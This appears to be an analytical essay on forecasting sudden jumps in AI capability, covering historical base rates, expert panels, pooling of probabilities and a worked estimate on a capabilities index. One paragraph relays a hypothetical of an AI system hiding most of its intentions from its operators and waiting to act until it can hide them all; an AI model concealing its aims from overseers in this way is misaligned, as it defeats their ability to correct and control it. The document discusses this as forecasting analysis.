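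Such a test could take ten years or more. Kokotajlo suggested a faster way, checking how surprised people were at the time by the jumps that AI Impacts found. AI Impacts chose these jumps because they broke a trend, so the sample should be less biased towards surprising stories than the anecdotes about Rutherford and Fermi. The superconductor of 1987 surprised nearly all specialists, but the cable of 1866 and the missile of 1957 may have surprised few.

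The researchers would also have to look for predictions of jumps that never came. Suppose specialists had predicted six of ten historical jumps. That would be impressive if they had also predicted only four jumps that never came, but if they had predicted sixty, only about 9% of their predictions would have come true. Finding the failed predictions would be slow, because few histories cover breakthroughs that didn't happen.

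## Combining history, trends and experts in one estimate

Nobody has shown that trend models or experts forecast jumps well, so a forecaster has good reason to use both. She can start with a historical prior and adjust it for the specifics of the case. Sempere did this for AI in 2020. He started with a 10% chance that a technology ever makes a large robust jump, and a yearly rate of 1% for those that do. For AI, he raised these figures to 30% and 2%. He admitted that he had no principled method for these adjustments and was drawing on his experience as a forecaster.

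The first change implies fairly strong evidence. It raises the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, or about fourfold. In effect, Sempere judged that what he knew about AI was four times as likely if AI will make such a jump as if it won't. Together, the two changes raise the chance of a jump within ten years more than fivefold:

before: 10% × (1 − 0.99^10) ≈ 1.0%

after: 30% × (1 − 0.98^10) ≈ 5.5%

Raising only the 10% would have given 2.9%, and raising only the yearly rate would have given 1.8%. The only reason specific to AI that Sempere mentioned was that GPT-3 might have been a jump, but other people disputed this, and it hardly justifies a factor of four on its own.

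One AI researcher, replying to Sempere, instead lowered his estimate from the 24% of technologies with a big jump. He thought 5% might be reasonable for AI, before allowing for the chance that his whole way of reasoning was wrong. He saw nothing in AI like the new physics behind nuclear weapons. The field was also sixty years old, so people might already have found the easy improvements. Finally, a jump around human-level AI is a more specific event than a jump at some point in AI's history.

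Going from 24% to 5% divides the odds by six. But the last reason redefines the event and adds no evidence about AI, so the evidence against a jump must be weaker than six to one. An analyst who wants to use either adjustment has to check which event it applied to.

### Arguments for and against a jump in AI

Christiano's argument that slightly worse versions usually come first depends on competition. The Wright brothers could surprise the world because few people were working on aeroplanes and the first aeroplanes made almost no money. AI now attracts far more money and talent, so a developer is less likely to find a huge improvement that everyone else has missed.

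Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a precursor with 95% of the ideas often has far less than 10% of the impact. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. This is a fair challenge to the inference that similar technology will have similar impact. But he picked Amazon, an extreme success, in hindsight, and its market value depends on beating rivals as well as on what it can do.

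His other main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have built no power stations or spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness, and progress tends to be smoother on whatever people are trying to improve. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and the ability to share inventions.

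Yudkowsky's best reply is that evolution's aim doesn't matter much here. A fairly small change in design produced an ability that works in thousands of new situations, so such changes exist and a developer might find one. However, this happened once in the evolutionary record, so we know it is possible but have almost no information about how often it happens.

A jump can also occur when smooth progress crosses a threshold. AI Impacts considers a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would also cost far more. This is a good argument that economic value changes smoothly, provided people know about the threshold in advance.

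Experts may not know about a threshold, and some thresholds have nothing to do with price. Yudkowsky imagines an AI system that could hide 95% of its intentions from its operators. It would have good reason to wait, while a slightly better system that could hide all of them might act. A small gain in ability would then cause a large change in behaviour. That change matters for a forecast of what AI systems do, even though a capability index might show nothing unusual.

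Intelligence might also depend on one simple method, so that finding it would bring most of the gain at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare. It would change its mind if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps often. It would also expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure people had been trying to improve.

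The arrival of reasoning models comes close to meeting this last condition. OpenAI's o1-mini was about ten months ahead of the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is just short of a large jump if one year on the index is treated as equivalent to a century in slower trends. This case deserves some weight, especially since the review dates from 2018 and AI Impacts last updated it in May 2020.

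### AI systems that do AI research

The argument for a jump that has changed most since then is that AI systems could speed up AI research. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a gradual version, in which early coding systems help a little, later ones help more, and near-human systems eventually do most of the work. The early stages take slightly less time than expected, and the late stages take much less. The post contrasts this with a world in which a single key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond.

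AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate. Christiano would add that AI systems that are mediocre at AI research should come before excellent ones, so people would see the acceleration begin. Yudkowsky thinks it might begin inside a company and be far advanced before outsiders noticed.

Existing data support neither side strongly. Reasoning models can explain much of the ECI's acceleration in 2024, and the evidence of another acceleration since then is weak. METR found that AI tools slowed programmers down, but it tested tools from early 2025. If AI has made research 10% faster, the ECI would be rising by about 15.4 points a year instead of 14, a difference too small to detect in a series this short.

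Even a strong feedback loop might not produce the 28-point lead that the model question requires. To gain that lead 50 days after the last record, a new model would need progress at sixteen times the trend rate. After six months without a record, five times the trend rate would be enough. A feedback loop is therefore more likely to count as a jump if companies delay releasing their best models.

One way to turn these arguments into a number is to give each general view a weight. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance that AI ever makes a large robust jump is 90% if Yudkowsky's view is right and 5% if the gradual view is right. Sempere's original 10% then corresponds to a weight of about 6% on Yudkowsky's view, and his adjusted 30% to a weight of about 29%. Someone who finds the reply about evolution persuasive could defend 29%, but a much smaller increase from 6% makes more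 sense for someone who thinks the reply shows only that sudden gains are possible.

### Pooling two probabilities

Suppose history suggests a 2% chance of a jump and a panel of experts says 20%. The simplest way to pool them is to average the probabilities, which gives 11%. The main alternative is to average the logarithms of the odds. The two odds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 4:

√(1/49 × 1/4) = 1/14

Odds of 1 to 14 are one chance in 15, or about 6.7%.

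Averaging the probabilities is correct if one source is right and the analyst has no idea which. She might think that the historical reference class either applies to AI or is irrelevant. The true figure is then equally likely to be 2% or 20%, and the average is 11%.

Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both sources have weighed much the same evidence and made different errors. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends this rule, also called logarithmic pooling, for experts who have read the same articles and reached different conclusions. The rule also gives the same result whether the analyst updates on new evidence before or after pooling. If a discovery triples the odds of a jump, she gets odds of 3 to 14, or 17.6%, in either order. Averaging probabilities gives 24% if she updates first and 27% if she pools first.

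However, one overconfident source can ruin an average of log-odds. If the historical estimate were one in a million instead of 2%, the pooled figure would fall to 0.05%, and if either estimate were zero, the result would be zero whatever the other was. Averaging probabilities would still give about 10% in both cases. Before using log-odds, an analyst should therefore check whether anyone has grounds for a probability that small.

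People can disagree so widely that the combined estimate depends heavily on the rule used to average their forecasts. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. By the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Averaging these two probabilities gives 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%. The forecasts were not about a technological jump, but a panel on jumps could easily be as divided.

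The concerned group had started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.10%, and discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The sceptics gave more weight to the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group to multi-step theoretical arguments. A forecaster who combines history with theory has to decide how much weight to give each, even if she uses a pooling formula.

There is no accepted theory of which rule is best. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, reviewed the research and found that elaborate weighting schemes had usually improved only slightly on equal weights. They also describe a mathematical result showing that averaging several experts' well-calibrated distributions produces one that is too wide. The proposed corrections require past forecasts with known outcomes, which forecasters of jumps mostly lack.

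### Counting the same evidence twice

Both pooling rules give an answer between the two sources, which isn't always right. Suppose two experts both accept the historical 2%, and each then learns something about AI that raises their estimate to 20%. Going from odds of 1 to 49 to odds of 1 to 4 takes evidence of 12.25 to one. If they learned the same thing, the answer is 20%. If they learned independent things, the analyst should multiply both factors:

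1/49 × 12.25 × 12.25 ≈ 3.1

Those odds correspond to a probability of 75%. If we treat the experts as sharing half of their evidence, by using a combined factor of 12.25^1.5, the probability is 47%.

If these experts already started from the historical 2%, averaging their 20% with it would count history twice and make the estimate too low. If they ignored history, leaving it out would make the estimate too high. To find out, the analyst can ask each expert for a starting point, the main reasons for moving away from it, and the sources behind those reasons. If ten experts all cite the same benchmark result, their estimates are closer to one source of evidence than to ten.

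### Giving each source the task it does best

A forecaster can use expert judgement to decide which historical trends apply to a new technology, instead of making a separate estimate from each source and pooling the two. In *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2024) rate the technology's components and assign each the measured rate of cost reduction of similar mature technologies. They project that removing carbon dioxide from the air by machine will cost $226 to $835 per tonne at a scale of one billion tonnes. The wide range is reasonable for a technology with almost no record of its own.

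Geothermal power shows why the division is useful. The International Energy Agency used expert judgement to project that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. But *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* finds that the cost of conventional plants rose by about 20% with each doubling of worldwide capacity. Even at the best national rate, a fall of 18% per doubling in the United States, an 80% fall would take about eight doublings. New kinds of geothermal plant start from a small base and could double quickly, but eight doublings in a decade would still be a lot.

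The data alone couldn't explain the rise. The researchers interviewed 51 experts, who said that developers had used up the best sites, that underground conditions vary, and that drilling crews' knowledge is hard to pass on. Such explanations help a forecaster decide how much of the old record applies to a new design, a task that suits experts well.

A similar method could work for jumps. Suppose that 20% of technologies with a sharp threshold, such as the range needed to cross an ocean, have made a large jump, compared with 5% of the others. If experts think there is a 40% chance that AI has such a threshold, the prior for AI is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5%, or 11%. These numbers are invented, and someone would have to sort the historical cases by feature before using the method for a real estimate.

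### From a benchmark score to a real effect

Experts can also translate a measured score into an estimate of real-world risk. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried this with Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). They told security experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of developing and deploying working malware without AI, and showed them five challenges of increasing difficulty. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that challenge but nothing harder.

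The experts put the criminals' chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest challenges. A forecaster could combine these estimates with a trend in benchmark scores. If she gave a 70% chance that next year's models will solve the hardest challenges, and used the middle of each range, she would estimate the criminals' chance of success at 0.7 × 52.5% + 0.3 × 32.5%, or about 47%.

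The study was a small pilot. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the study. The remaining five worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the challenges measure. One group thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The other thought real attacks are much messier than isolated puzzles.

On the fourth challenge, discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the two groups. The three experts in one group first said 55%, 40% and 60%, then 60%, 55% and 60% after discussion. The two in the other group first said 35% and 32%, then both said 33%. An analyst who saw only one group would have mistaken its agreement for confidence. Some participants also felt that seeing the challenges in order of difficulty had encouraged them to raise their estimate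 each time.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to whole chains of events. Experts estimate each uncertain quantity at five levels of AI capability, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Since a model can contain dozens of these quantities, the work takes far longer than Murray's two-hour workshop.

### Splitting the question into parts

Dividing a question into steps lets a forecaster use the most suitable source for each one, but multiplying the steps' probabilities can give a misleading answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reach their figure by multiplying the probabilities of a number of necessary steps. Multiplying many probabilities easily gives a small result. Ten steps with a 60% chance each give 0.6%. But if the first step has a 60% chance and its success raises the chance of each later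 step to 90%, the result is 23%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid as long as each one is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. People find such probabilities hard to estimate because they have to picture a world in which several surprising things have already happened. A single chain also leaves out any other routes to the same result.

Jackson and colleagues discuss a more flexible tool, the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. New evidence about one event updates the probabilities of the others. The drawback is the number of probabilities someone has to supply. Ten yes-or-no events need 1,023 if every event can depend on all the earlier ones, but only 19 if each event after the first depends on just one other. A forecaster with little data should therefore keep the diagram simple.

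### A complete estimate

The model question is whether any AI model released from 2027 to 2029 will be at least 28 points ahead of the ECI's trend. The following estimate combines history, arguments about AI and an invented panel. Two other inputs are judgements.

1. History. Assume a first-year probability of 1 in 100, between the rates per calendar year and per record. After two years without such a jump, the chance for the next three is 3 ÷ 104, or 2.9%.
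2. Arguments about AI. Assume that they roughly cancel out, so the odds stay the same.
3. Experts. Suppose the panel's median is 5%, and that its members did not start from the historical rate.
4. Pooling. Average the log-odds of 2.9% and 5% with equal weights. The result is 3.8%.

The next table changes one choice at a time. It uses the factors of six for the arguments against and four for those in favour, although both came from forecasts of somewhat different events.

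| Choice | Values tried | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First-year probability from history | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | 1.2% to 10.7% |
| Effect of the arguments on the historical odds | Divided by 6 to multiplied by 4 | 1.6% to 7.3% |
| Panel's median | 1% to 20% | 1.7% to 7.9% |
| Weight on history | 80% to 20% | 3.2% to 4.5% |
| Pooling rule | Log-odds or probabilities | 3.8% or 3.9% |

The historical rate affects the combined estimate most, mainly because nobody knows whether to count opportunities for a jump in years or in records. The pooling rule hardly matters here because the two sources nearly agree. But if the historical estimate were 0.3% and the panel's were 20%, averaging log-odds would give 2.7%, while averaging probabilities would give 10%.

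Setting the first three inputs to their lowest values gives 0.2%, and setting them to their highest gives 34%, but all three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, an analyst can express the change in the estimate from each input in log-odds, square the changes, add them and take the square root. This gives a range of about 0.7% to 15%. The average probability across this range is about 5.5%, higher than the central 3.8%, because the true probability could be further above the central estimate than below it. For a decision that depends on expected losses, 5.5% is the better single number.

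The definition of the event can affect the estimate more than anything in the table. Lowering the required lead from 28 points to 7 points (six months) raises the chance of a qualifying release within three years from under 1% to roughly a third, if the spread of past steps on the ECI holds and their logarithms follow a bell curve. That calculation ignores uncertainty in the scores, but no plausible change to the pooling rule or the weights would have a comparable effect. Forecasters who disagree by a factor of ten should therefore first check whether they are using the same definition.

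### The case against giving a number

Some critics would say that a range from 0.7% to 15% shows that the exercise is pointless. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a related argument about forecasts of human extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory, or her own track record. Scientists can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and well-understood physics. Extinction from AI has no similar events and no such theory, so the essay concludes that the published probabilities are guesses that look more scientific than they are.

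A forecaster's good record doesn't help much either. In the essay's example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports anything below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead. The essay accepts forecasts as research or for private decisions, but objects to governments imposing burdens on people, for instance by restricting open AI models, without being able to explain the probability behind the decision.

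The objection has less force against forecasts of jumps, because technological jumps have happened many times and we can use the ECI to check whether this one happens. But it still applies to the choice of reference class and to the far tail, which account for most of the range. It applies fully to any inference from a benchmark jump to a catastrophe.

Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes supplementing probability with other measures of uncertainty. For example, suppose a die has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Judging by the visible sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1 in 3. Belief, Lohn's term for the strength of the evidence for a star, is only 1 in 6, because only one side certainly has a star. Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star, is 4 in 6, because two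 sides are certainly blank.

Experts can express a forecast as three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that an event will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N) and their ignorance. The probability is C ÷ (C + N). An expert who claims to know everything relevant and one who knows very little could both give a jump a 4% chance, the first with 0.04, 0.96 and 0, and the second with 0.002, 0.048 and 0.95. The Plausibility of a jump, which is C plus ignorance, is 4% for the first expert and 95% for the second. A policymaker would want to know this difference, because further research could change the second expert's answer much more than the first's.

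The method has its own problems, some of which Lohn acknowledges. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to there being no catastrophe, a standard formula gives a combined Belief of 4.2%, lower than either expert's. If they assign the remainder to "don't know" instead, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%.

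The 4.2% also depends on a hidden prior. Bayes' rule gives that figure if the prior probability of a catastrophe was 50%, which makes both experts' estimates evidence against one. If the prior was 2%, the same estimates are evidence in favour, and the answer is 68%. The 2% prior is much more sensible for a rare event such as a jump. Almost any poorly understood event also has high Plausibility, so a government can't use that measure alone to decide which risks to deal with first. Lohn would keep asking experts for probabilities and add questions about the strength of the evidence on each side.

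The usual reply to people who won't give a probability is that their decisions imply one anyway. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $500 million of damage if a jump happened. On expected cost, it is worth buying if the chance of a jump is above 2%, so a government that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower. But the decision doesn't show how much lower, and the government may have had other reasons, such as fairness to those who would pay.

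A wide range can still guide a decision. If the precaution cost $1 million, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%. The whole range, from 0.7% to 15%, is above that threshold, so the government could go ahead without settling the disputes behind the estimate. At $100 million, the threshold would be 20%, above the whole range, and the precaution would not be worthwhile. At $10 million, the threshold would be 2%, inside the range, and the government would have to narrow the estimate or find a cheaper precaution.
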